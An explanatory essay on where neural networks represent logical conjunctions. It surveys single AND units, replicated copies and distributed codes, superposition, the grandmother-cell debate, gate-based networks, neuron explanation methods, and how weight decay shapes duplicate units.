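# Where Neural Networks Represent Logical Conjunctions: Single Units, Copies and Distributed Codes

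## Conjunctions, units and three ways of storing them

A logical conjunction, or AND, is a statement that is true only when all of its parts are true. "This text mentions a king and it is about France" is true in only one of four possible cases, when the text both mentions a king and is about France. Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, constantly have to detect combinations like this. The detectors form during training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody programs them in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know where in the network these detectors are. A detector might be located in one component, in several interchangeable copies, or across many components, none of which detects the combination by itself.

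### Layers, units and writes

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each entry in a hidden layer's list is a unit, or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. To compute an activation, the layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero.

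Computing AND requires a nonlinearity. Suppose a weighted sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, plus a constant, equaled their AND. The result must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so the constant is 0. It must also be 0 when only one input is 1, so both weights are 0. But then the result is also 0 when both inputs are 1, where AND is 1.

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Their feed-forward layers read this list, compute unit activations, and add the results back to it. Each unit's contribution, called its write, is a fixed vector scaled by the unit's activation. A unit therefore has an input side, what it detects, and an output side, what it writes. The two need not match. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a language model that constrains what each unit detects but leaves its write free.

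A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and here it is either present (1) or absent (0). A readout is a weighted sum of activations, plus a constant, that recovers a feature's value.

### One AND in three small layers

Let *a* be 1 when the text mentions a king and *b* be 1 when it is about France. Each of the three layers below has four units and stores *a* AND *b*.

In the localised layer, unit 1 is on exactly when *a* and *b* are both 1, which a single ReLU unit can compute, and the other three units (dots in the table) are unrelated to this conjunction. In the replicated layer, all four units compute the conjunction. In the distributed layer, unit 1 copies *a*, unit 2 copies *b*, unit 3 computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), which is on for a king without France, and unit 4 computes ReLU(*b* − *a*), which is on for France without a king.

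| *a* (king) | *b* (France) | *a* AND *b* | Localised layer | Replicated layer | Distributed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 · · · | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 · · · | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 · · · | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 · · · | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |

In the localised layer, unit 1 alone shows whether the conjunction is true, and the other units don't help. In the replicated layer, any single unit shows this. In the distributed layer, the readout is half of (unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 − unit 4), which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 down the rows.

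A single unit of the distributed layer can rule out the conjunction but cannot confirm it. If unit 1 is off, there is no king, and therefore no French king. If unit 1 is on, the king may be French or Danish. The conjunction is false whenever unit 3 is on, but three of the four cases remain possible when it is off. If all four cases are equally common, always answering "absent" is correct three times in four, and the best guess from any one of these units is no more accurate.

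In general, a feature is localised when it can be read from one unit's activation, replicated when it can be read from each of several units alone, and distributed when it can be read from some combination of units but not from any single unit. Reading a distributed feature may not require every unit. Here, unit 1 minus unit 3 equals the conjunction, and so does unit 2 minus unit 4. The individual units can also be easy to interpret, and each of these four has a plain description in English.

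### Directions, sparsity and superposition

Four activations are also the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and much of the literature uses this geometric view. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's value. A feature stored on one unit is the special case where its direction lies along that unit's axis.

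The axes of a hidden layer are special because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. A model's word embeddings have no special axes, because one can apply an invertible linear map to them and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model's outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for places where the architecture singles out the axes. The question of which unit holds a conjunction only makes sense in those places.

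A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that the readout for one feature also picks up other active features whose directions overlap with its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own readout is 1 and the other two are −½, which a ReLU turns into 0, so recovery is perfect. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active.

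The scheme helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. A network with a ReLU on its output did the same on dense data, but represented more features as they became sparser. It started with the less important ones, at first storing them in pairs in which one feature's direction was exactly the negative of the other's.

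A layer that stores two features as an opposite pair can preserve nearly all of each feature's variance and still lose their conjunction. Shi and colleagues analyse two independent features, each active with probability *p*, stored as the single number *a* − *b*. A ReLU decoder errs only when both are on, which happens with probability *p*², and for *p* = 0.01 it recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. But the stored number is zero whether both features are on or both are off, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart to compute *a* AND *b*.

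### Polysemantic, distributed and superposed

"Polysemantic", "distributed" and "superposed" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. "Polysemantic" describes a unit that responds to several unrelated things. "Distributed" describes how a layer represents a given feature. "Superposed" describes a set of features whose directions overlap, usually because there are more features than dimensions.

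A rotation separates them. Put two features on two units, one each, and turn the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The first feature now has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, and each feature has become distributed. But the directions are still perpendicular, so a readout along one gets nothing from the other, and turning the arrangement back restores the original with no loss. As Shi and colleagues point out, there is no superposition here at all. (A ReLU layer would have to add a constant to keep the first unit from going negative, and the readout would subtract it again.)

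The distributed layer in the table is a different kind of counterexample, because it spreads the conjunction across units even though none of them mixes unrelated things. The only safe implication is that if a layer represents more features than it has units, some unit has to help represent more than one of them.

Polysemantic units also have sources other than rotation. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network that has to multiply two numbers *x* and *y*, which is the same as AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. A natural solution uses the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, with units that track *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Someone inspecting an *x* + *y* unit would see it fire for large *x* and for large *y*, and might conclude that the network was short of space, even though the problem has only two dimensions. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows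 that units can also become polysemantic by chance, because random starting weights sometimes link two features most strongly to the same unit, and training then strengthens the overlap even when there are units to spare.

### Four questions that sound like one

"Where does the network represent this conjunction?" can mean at least four things.

One way to locate a conjunction in a network is to find where the network computes it, that is, where a nonlinearity first turns separate signals for *a* and *b* into something that contains their AND. Later layers may only carry the result along. In the distributed layer above, the ReLUs on units 3 and 4 perform this step, although no unit's activation equals the conjunction.

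Asking where a network represents a conjunction can also mean asking where an observer can read it, which is a much weaker question. Plaut and McClelland observe in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that the retina holds all the information needed to recognise an object but cannot recognise anything by itself. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a layer of an artificial network with one unit for every pairing of a colour with a shape. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on the activations, would easily find "red" there by adding up the red-circle unit, the red-square unit and so on, though Olah would not say that the layer has a "red" feature. What can be read also depends on the readout used. In the rotated pair, the second unit reaches 1.41 only when both features are present, so a threshold on that unit reads their AND, while no weighted sum of the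 two units can. With the opposite pair, a linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

Activations alone don't show which units the next layer uses. In the replicated layer, the four activations would be identical even if the next layer took its input from unit 1 alone and gave the other three a weight of zero. To find out which units are used, one has to change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Conversely, Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without ever reconstructing its value accurately.

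The last question is whether a person can name what a unit does. Oskin found that most of the feed-forward detectors in his model were selective, but only about half had outputs that decode to a category of words. It can also be too easy to find a name. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that examined the inputs that most strongly activate a direction and found coherent-looking patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. A good label is therefore weak evidence about any of the other three questions.

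### The older debate over local and distributed codes

Neuroscientists and psychologists debated nearly the same choice long before researchers looked for conjunctions in transformers. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a fictional story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, and removing them leaves the patient with no concept of his mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already seriously proposed such cells in 1967, calling them "gnostic" neurons. Lettvin's 18,000 cells are a replicated code, and Gross says this kind of redundancy might make the loss of a cell or two harmless. The opposing view was that a pattern over many cells, each responding a little differently,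 represents the grandmother.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of the distributed view. It defines a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. An early example shows why conjunctions are difficult. If one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position, two dots activate two units in each group, and nothing shows which horizontal value belongs with which vertical one. Using one unit for each combination solves this, but accuracy then grows only with the square root of the number of units. Broad, overlapping units are far more accurate for the same number of units, provided that the things to be represented are sparse.

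Hinton and colleagues illustrate their compromise with strings made of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *f*, of which only *wig* and *leg* are words. No weighting of the individual letters separates words from non-words. One unit per word would separate them, but so would units for the letter pairs *wi* and *le*, together with the unit for *g*. They call this second scheme a conjunctive distributed representation, in which each pair has its own unit but each word is represented by a combination of units.

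They also trained a network to link 20 letter strings to meanings through 20 intermediate units. Removing any one of those units typically raised the error rate slightly for several words but did not make the network lose any word entirely.

Jeffrey Bowers revived the localist side in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). His key claim, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, is that a unit "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. This is stricter than the sense of "localised" used above, which requires only that one unit be enough to read the feature. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and his co-authors argued that such units are useful because when several non-selective patterns are active together, they blend into an ambiguous pattern. They called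 this the "superposition catastrophe". "Superposition" now has a slightly different meaning, but the opposite pair above has much the same problem.

Plaut and McClelland replied that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the letter units are local for letters and distributed for words. They added that most localist theories assume redundant copies of units, so under both localist and distributed theories, each thing activates many units and each unit responds at least partly to many things. They also doubted that anyone could say what counts as one entity, and asked whether a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table needed its own neuron. Bowers answered in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that grandmother cell theory covers only familiar categories, so it needs a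 cell for that tulip only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips.

The point about relativity seems right, and it is the reason to choose a conjunction before asking how a layer stores it. Plaut and McClelland also argued that showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on every possible thing. That takes four tests for a layer with two binary inputs, but it is as impossible for a language model as it is for a brain. In a language model, though, a researcher can record every unit and silence any of them.

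## One unit per conjunction

A single unit can compute a conjunction by adding its inputs or by multiplying them. The two methods give the same result when every input is exactly 0 or 1, but different results when inputs take other values.

### Adding and multiplying

A threshold unit with inputs *a* and *b* outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). If both features are present, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is present, the output is 0. If neither is present, the total is −1, which the ReLU changes to 0.

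For *k* inputs, the formula becomes ReLU(sum − *k* + 1). One missing input lowers the sum to *k* − 1, so the unit outputs 0. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) uses this gate to write network weights by hand. Replacing *b* with 1 − *b* negates that input. "A king but not France" therefore becomes ReLU(*a* + (1 − *b*) − 1), or ReLU(*a* − *b*), which is unit 3 of the distributed layer above.

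A product unit outputs *a* × *b*. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, often uses this product as its AND. Many language models have gated layers, which multiply pairs of separately computed numbers.

| *a* | *b* | Threshold: ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Product: *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
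| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When both inputs are 0.7, the two units give nearly the same output. For inputs between 0 and 1, the product exceeds the threshold unit's output by at most (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 0.09 in this example, and neither output is larger than the smaller input. Both units are reasonable versions of AND on that range, and the threshold unit is stricter.

The threshold unit fails when an input exceeds 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, it outputs 1, as if both features were present, because the extra *a* offsets the missing *b*. This can happen in practice because ReLU activations have no upper limit. A product avoids this error because it is 0 whenever either input is 0. But it also needs bounded inputs, since 2 × 0.5 and −1 × −1 both equal 1.

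A single large input can activate an AND module even when the module's output is capped. The AND module in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) subtracts a second ReLU so that the output never exceeds 1, but inputs of 2 and 0 still give 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios therefore claim a logical meaning for their gates only when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

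Small errors also add up as a conjunction gets longer. If a ten-part AND has nine inputs at 1.1 and the tenth at 0, the threshold unit outputs 9.9 − 9 = 0.9, although one part is missing. With all ten inputs at 0.9, it outputs 0, although every part is nearly complete. The product of the inputs is 0 in the first case and about 0.35 in the second.

A threshold unit computes AND reliably when the combined error of its inputs is well below 1. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) formalize this by requiring each feature's readout to be within some ε of its true value on every input. A two-input threshold unit is then off by less than 2ε, so with ε = 0.1 it outputs more than 0.8 when both features are present and less than 0.2 otherwise. They also prove that it isn't enough for a linear boundary to separate "present" from "absent" for each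 feature, because the gap between the two can be arbitrarily small and there may be no layer that makes the AND linearly separable. A probe can therefore classify two features perfectly even when a threshold unit couldn't compute their AND.

### Why one ReLU cannot compute OR

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that a single ReLU unit can compute an AND of any number of inputs but cannot compute an OR of two or more. To compute OR, the unit must output 0 when all inputs are 0, so its constant *c* must be zero or negative. It must output 1 when exactly one input is on, so each input's weight must be 1 − *c*. With two inputs on, the output is then 2(1 − *c*) + *c* = 2 − *c*, which is at least 2, but OR requires 1.

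A single ReLU unit can compute AND, but not OR, with outputs of exactly 0 and 1, because ReLU maps all negative totals to 0 but does not cap large totals at 1. AND has many false cases, which can all map to 0, and only one true case, which can map to 1. OR has several true cases with different totals, so one unit cannot map them all to 1. A second layer fixes this. Bates computes OR as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)), the negation of "neither *a* nor *b*".

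The lemma concerns exact outputs. The unit ReLU(*a* + *b*) outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. It therefore counts as an OR unit if we only check whether its output is positive, but not if the output must equal 1 whenever *a* OR *b* is true.

### The price of a unit for every pair

A set of *m* features has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer that gives every pair its own unit needs 4,950 units for 100 features and 499,500 for 1,000. Covering all three-way conjunctions of 100 features in the same way would require another 161,700 units. Hänni and colleagues call using one unit per pair the naive solution and contrast it with their Universal-AND construction, in which pairs share units.

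A network that needs only some of the pairs can use far fewer units. One of the networks that Bates compiles checks whether parentheses balance by simulating a machine with six states and five symbols. It has 30 AND units, one for each pair of state and symbol, and the machine's rules use only 11 of them. Because the machine is in one state and reads one symbol at a time, exactly one of these units is on at each step. The next layer can simply add their contributions, so the difficulty with OR doesn't arise.

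### Networks built from gates

Bates sets every weight by hand. Other researchers have trained networks whose units, or small groups of units, are gates by design.

*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) describes stochastic Boolean circuits in which each unit draws two inputs from the previous layer and one of the 16 possible two-input gates. Training adjusts the probabilities of these draws. The circuits were trained on complete truth tables of random logical formulas, and a circuit counted as successful only if it got every row right. The circuits succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time, against 98.7 to 99.9 per cent for ordinary ReLU networks of matched sizes. Requiring units to be gates therefore lowered the success rate only slightly, though the test measured how well the models fit a table they had seen in full.

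Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested generalisation to unseen rows. Their algorithm finds the input bits that the current errors are most sensitive to, fits a logical formula to those bits, and repeats this on the remaining errors. It then translates the finished circuit into a ReLU network. Each gate corresponds to an identifiable unit or small group of units, so not every unit has a meaning of its own.

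The method did best when a formula of the permitted size could express the whole function. On functions that depended on 8 of 15 bits, with 1,000 of the 32,768 rows used for training, it was right on 99.3 per cent of rows, compared with 72.7 per cent for a conventionally trained network of the same depth and width. With 23 bits and 4,000 training rows, its accuracy fell to 60.7 per cent, because too few pairs of training rows differed in just one bit for it to find the important bits. When trained on every row of a 20-bit table, it reached only 91.8 per cent, while the conventional network reached 100 per cent.

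*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) computes AND as a product. Each input has a degree of truth *c* and a weight *w*, and contributes a factor of 1 − *w*(1 − *c*). With *w* = 1 the factor is *c*, so the input is required, and with *w* = 0 the factor is 1, so the input is ignored. A negative weight requires a feature to be absent. The unit multiplies these factors and a constant that allows for relevant facts missing from the data. A layer of AND units feeds an OR unit for each class. After training, the method rounds each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so every AND unit can be read as a rule.

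They compared it with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), an earlier network that also has AND and OR units but ends in an ordinary weighted sum. The table gives each model's average number of rules and its F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

| Data set | Neural logic network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (has X won?) | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 313.6 |
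| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9.2 | 99.5 | 461.8 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 101.0 |
| Adult (census data) | 65.4 | 69.2 | 80.3 | 2,855.2 |

On tic-tac-toe, the neural logic network learned exactly the eight winning lines, each as a single three-part AND. The RRL was equally accurate, but its hundreds of rules included only three quarters of those lines on average. Perreault and colleagues attribute this to the final weighted sum, which lets many small rules jointly determine the output. So even a layer made entirely of logic gates can spread the relevant conjunction across many units.

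Their own network loses a lot of accuracy when the task has no short logical description. It scored below 58 on predicting which way a balance scale tips. The answer depends on comparing two products of weight and distance, and a rule set would have to list all 625 cases. Multiplication also makes the network harder to train, because the gradients used to adjust its weights shrink towards zero.

### Conjunctive units in ordinarily trained networks

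Ordinary training does not require a unit to be a gate. Li and colleagues ran every possible input through their conventional ReLU networks and counted the hidden units that took at most two values, as any exact gate must. Only about 11 per cent of units in the first hidden layer met this test, and about 20 per cent across all hidden layers. These figures are a poor estimate of how many AND units there are, because the test counts units that are always off or that copy a single input. It also excludes any unit that outputs 0 whenever the conjunction is false but sometimes 0.8 and sometimes 1.3 when it is true.

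For image classifiers, researchers instead use labelled images to find a logical description of each unit. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced the standard method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network trained to recognise scenes, using photographs in which people had marked objects, parts and colours pixel by pixel. They counted a unit as firing where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then searched for the combination of marked concepts, joined with AND, OR and NOT, whose region best overlapped the firing region. The measure of overlap was intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

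Longer formulas fit better, but the average fit was still poor. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and found that 88 had a coherent meaning, while 40 fired for at least some unrelated things. Only 10 of the 88 were mainly conjunctions, all of the form "this AND NOT that", such as (water OR river) AND NOT blue. The other 78 detected broader categories. For example, one that looked like a bullring detector responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

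They also found conjunctions in a small language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One unit tended to fire when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and its firing pushed the model towards "contradiction". Such rules are shortcuts. The better a logical formula described when a unit fired, the less accurate the model was when that unit was on (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31).

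The scores may be low because the search kept only a few candidates at each step and so missed better formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, tested this with an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. The older search had missed the best formula, or a more faithful way of connecting the same concepts, for 9 per cent of units in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. The misses often involved AND and AND NOT, so earlier work probably described some conjunctive units wrongly. But the better formulas scored only slightly higher. For the affected DenseNet units, mean IoU rose from 0.039 to 0.041, and researchers commonly treat units below 0.04 as uninterpretable.

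Another possibility is that the top 0.5 per cent of activations is the wrong range to examine. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model instead of people to mark the concepts, and finds a separate formula for each of five ranges of activation. Across 512 units of a ResNet-18, mean IoU was 0.212 for the weakest range and 0.079 for the strongest. Some of that gap may only reflect area, since large regions overlap more easily than small ones. Even so, only 21 per cent of the area where units fired most strongly lay inside the region their formula described. These formulas are rough summaries, and they fit worst at the strongest activations, where one would most expect a clean detector.

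### A matching formula may not be what the unit computes

Even a perfect match would not show that a unit computes a conjunction, because the method records only whether the unit's value passed a cut-off. A unit that only adds *a* and *b*, like the second unit of the rotated pair in the previous section, matches *a* AND *b* perfectly if the cut-off is high enough. With a lower cut-off it matches *a* OR *b* perfectly, but the next layer receives the same sum either way. This objection applies to the image results because the experimenters chose the cut-off, but for the language model, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero as firing, which is the ReLU's own cut-off.

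A formula can also stand in for a concept that nobody labelled. Mu and Andreas describe a unit that detects vertical rails, though its best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Similarly, "water AND NOT blue" could describe a single visual property, such as muddiness, that the network doesn't compute by combining water and blue.

Two formulas can also score the same because they differ only on cases missing from the data. The older search described one unit as (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin found that no image in the data showed a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supported excluding that combination. The optimal search returned (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit, which has the same score but a different meaning. The same problem occurs in gate networks. One of the tic-tac-toe networks that Perreault and colleagues trained was perfectly accurate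 but used "O holds no square on the diagonal" in place of "X holds the whole diagonal", which is equivalent on the finished games in the data.

To check whether a unit computes an AND, an experimenter can test the inputs on which the candidate functions differ. For a threshold unit with positive weights, a *k*-part AND needs only *k* + 1 tests, one with every part present and one with each part missing in turn. Removing more parts can only lower the unit's total input, so those cases need no separate tests. The method requires recording the activation itself and varying one part without changing anything else, which is hard to do with real images and sentences.

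Mu and Andreas pasted image patches or words into inputs to switch particular units on or off, and the model's answers changed as the units' formulas predicted. This shows that the formulas can predict behaviour, but not that the chosen unit caused the change, because the pasted patch or word also affects every other unit in the layer.

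## Many copies of the same conjunction

A unit can pass every test for AND and still have little effect on the network's output, because other units may compute the same conjunction. Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and writes a vector **v** when it is fully on. If we replace it with *r* units that have the same input weights and each write **v**/*r*, their outputs add up to **v** when both features are present and to zero otherwise, so the network computes exactly what it did before. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses the case *r* = 2, duplicating a unit and halving the output weights of both copies, as one of several ways to change a network's parts without changing its function.

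With 100 copies, any one of them shows whether the text is about a French king, but each copy silenced removes only 1 per cent of their combined output.

### Why weight decay tolerates copies

Weight decay, which most training includes, doesn't remove duplicate ReLU units. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

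An AND unit with input weights 1 and 1, constant −1, and a single output weight of √3 (about 1.73) is balanced, meaning that the squares of its input weights and constant have the same sum as the square of its output weight. Both are 3, for a total of 6. Doubling the input weights and constant while halving the output weight would leave the function unchanged but increase the total.

Making four copies and dividing only the output weight by four raises the sum of squared parameters from 6 to 12.75, because each copy keeps full-sized input weights. Halving every parameter instead keeps the sum at 6. Each copy then has input weights 0.5 and 0.5, constant −0.5 and output weight √3/2, and its squared parameters sum to 1.5. Its activation and output weight are both half as large, so it contributes a quarter of the original output.

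This works for any *r* because ReLU(*sz*) = *s* ReLU(*z*) for every positive *s*. Multiplying the input weights, the constant and the output weight by *s* = 1/√*r* gives each copy *s*² = 1/*r* of the original output and 1/*r* of the original sum of squared weights. The copies needn't be equal. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) proves that any set of scaling factors works if their squares sum to 1. Factors of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, give two copies that carry 36 and 64 per cent of the output. The theorem covers units without constants, but it extends to units with them because a constant is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

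Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that weight decay can even create exact copies, up to scale. They study networks with one hidden layer and one output. Wherever gradient training with weight decay can settle, two active units must be scaled copies of each other if their output weights have the same sign and their total inputs have the same sign on every training example. Aligning the units lowers the penalty because the lengths of two vectors add up to more than the length of their sum, unless the vectors point the same way. Once the units are aligned, one can merge them gradually without changing the loss at any point, so the penalty is no lower for one unit than for many copies.

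Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, calculate how much freedom remains in a simple case with one input and no constants. In the best solutions, the total squared weight of the units that respond to positive inputs is fixed, as is the total for negative inputs, but the number of units sharing each total can vary. In a sufficiently wide layer of *m* units, the set of these solutions has *m* − 2 dimensions. A layer of 100 such units could shift weight among its copies in 98 independent ways and remain optimal.

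Weight decay penalises some kinds of redundancy. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) describes how weight decay shrinks units that point in nearly the same direction but have output weights of opposite sign, since they partly cancel each other's outputs.

The derivation also depends on the type of unit. A sigmoid unit's output doesn't scale with its input, so each copy needs full-sized input weights. A product unit has three sets of weights, one for each factor and one for the output. If it is split into *r* equal copies, each set shrinks by a factor of ∛*r*, and the total weight penalty grows by the same factor, which is 1.26 for two copies. Weight decay therefore favours a single unit when a layer computes AND by multiplying, so the ReLU result does not carry over directly to language models with gated layers. Many language models are also trained with AdamW, an optimizer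 that shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Eshima and Yamada found that the two methods can behave very differently. When weight decay was so strong that setting all weights to zero minimised the penalised loss, plain gradient descent reached zero but AdamW did not.

### How training makes copies

During training, neurons in a layer that started out different often form groups with similar outputs. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) call this tendency condensation in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*.

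The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each unit's input weights and constant as a vector and compares directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. All the copies above have a similarity of 1 with the original, whatever their size. The AND unit ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) has the vector (1, 1, −1), and the OR unit ReLU(*a* + *b*), which is on when either feature is present, has (1, 1, 0). Their similarity is 0.82. Without the constants it would be 1, and the two units could not be distinguished by this measure.

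Several training settings encourage condensation:

- **Small starting weights.** Units first align in a few directions and usually split into more groups as training continues. The drawback is slow training. With large starting weights and no weight decay, a wide network can fit its data while its units hardly turn at all.
- **Dropout.** This method silences a random subset of units at each training step. If it silences half of them, a lone AND unit disappears on half the steps, while the total from 100 equal copies typically varies by about 10 per cent. Dropout therefore gives a positive reason to have copies, where weight decay merely permits them.
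- **Noise in the gradients.** If two units have identical weights, every training example changes them identically, so they stay identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) trained a two-unit network with random noise added to its labels, and the units' weights converged. Higher learning rates and more noise strengthened the effect, up to a point. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, argue that such mergers happen in discrete steps, sometimes joining whole groups at once, and observe that weight decay in AdamW also drives them.

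In October 2026, Xu, Lin and colleagues explained in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* how weight decay can produce condensation even from large starting weights. Their main example has one input, 200 ReLU units and four training points. The target function is 0.2 ReLU(*x* − 1/3) + 0.2 ReLU(−*x* − 1/3), so two units would be enough. Each would apply a threshold to *x*, just as an AND unit applies one to *a* + *b*. A unit has one input weight and one constant, so its direction is an angle. The spread of a group of units is the largest angle between any two of them.

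Training went through three stages. During fitting, the error on the training points fell quickly to its minimum at step 447, but the units still pointed in widely scattered directions. During compression, which lasted until about step 16,000, the units' contributions shrank and then levelled off, while the range of directions began to narrow. During condensation, which lasted until the run ended at step 80,000, the spread of the two main groups shrank roughly exponentially.

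Weight decay drives this process by continually shrinking the weights, so a small error always remains. Each unit turns towards a nearby direction in which its output would best reduce that error, and there are only finitely many such directions. As the weights shrink during compression, the error grows and turns the units more strongly. Once the contributions settle, these directions move slowly enough for the units to catch up. Xu and colleagues prove this last step for units that are already balanced and close to one of these directions.

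In a repeat run without weight decay, the network fitted the data just as quickly, but its units never condensed into tight groups. With weight decay, every unit that responded to at least one training point joined such a group. One of these was a weak extra group whose output barely varied with the input. Tests on more complicated targets also produced more groups than the target function needed. A large group of copies therefore does not prove that the task requires the function they compute.

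They also trained two small transformers on an arithmetic task, one with weight decay and one without. Weight decay aligned rows of the query and key matrices, and the model trained with it did much better on combinations of operations missing from its training data. But those matrices belong to the attention layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about the feed-forward units discussed here.

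### Copies, correlated units and dispensable units

Studies use "redundancy" for at least three different things. Two ReLU units are exact copies if the input weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Even if their output weights differ, a single unit with a suitably scaled sum of those weights can replace both without changing the network's output on any input. Correlated units have activations that rise and fall together on the tested inputs but may differ on others. A unit is dispensable if a particular task doesn't need it, perhaps because the unit does something unrelated.

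The best-known figures for language models mostly measure how correlated neurons are and how many can be removed. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied the language models BERT and XLNet. Within each model, they grouped neurons whose values were correlated over roughly 44,000 tokens of text, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained classifiers for a range of language tasks on the remaining neurons. They could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy.

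That does not mean that 85 per cent of BERT's neurons are copies. At the setting used for these figures, neurons could be grouped together if their average correlation was about 0.3, positive or negative. The "neurons" were also entries in the running list that passes between layers, not feed-forward units. Each layer adds to this list, so an entry will probably correlate with itself one layer later even if no detector is duplicated. In a separate test for particular tasks, Dalvi and colleagues counted neurons irrelevant to a task as redundant.

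*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that a model kept an 80 per cent success rate on addition prompts when all but about 1 per cent of its neurons were fixed at their average activations. The other neurons were therefore largely dispensable for addition.

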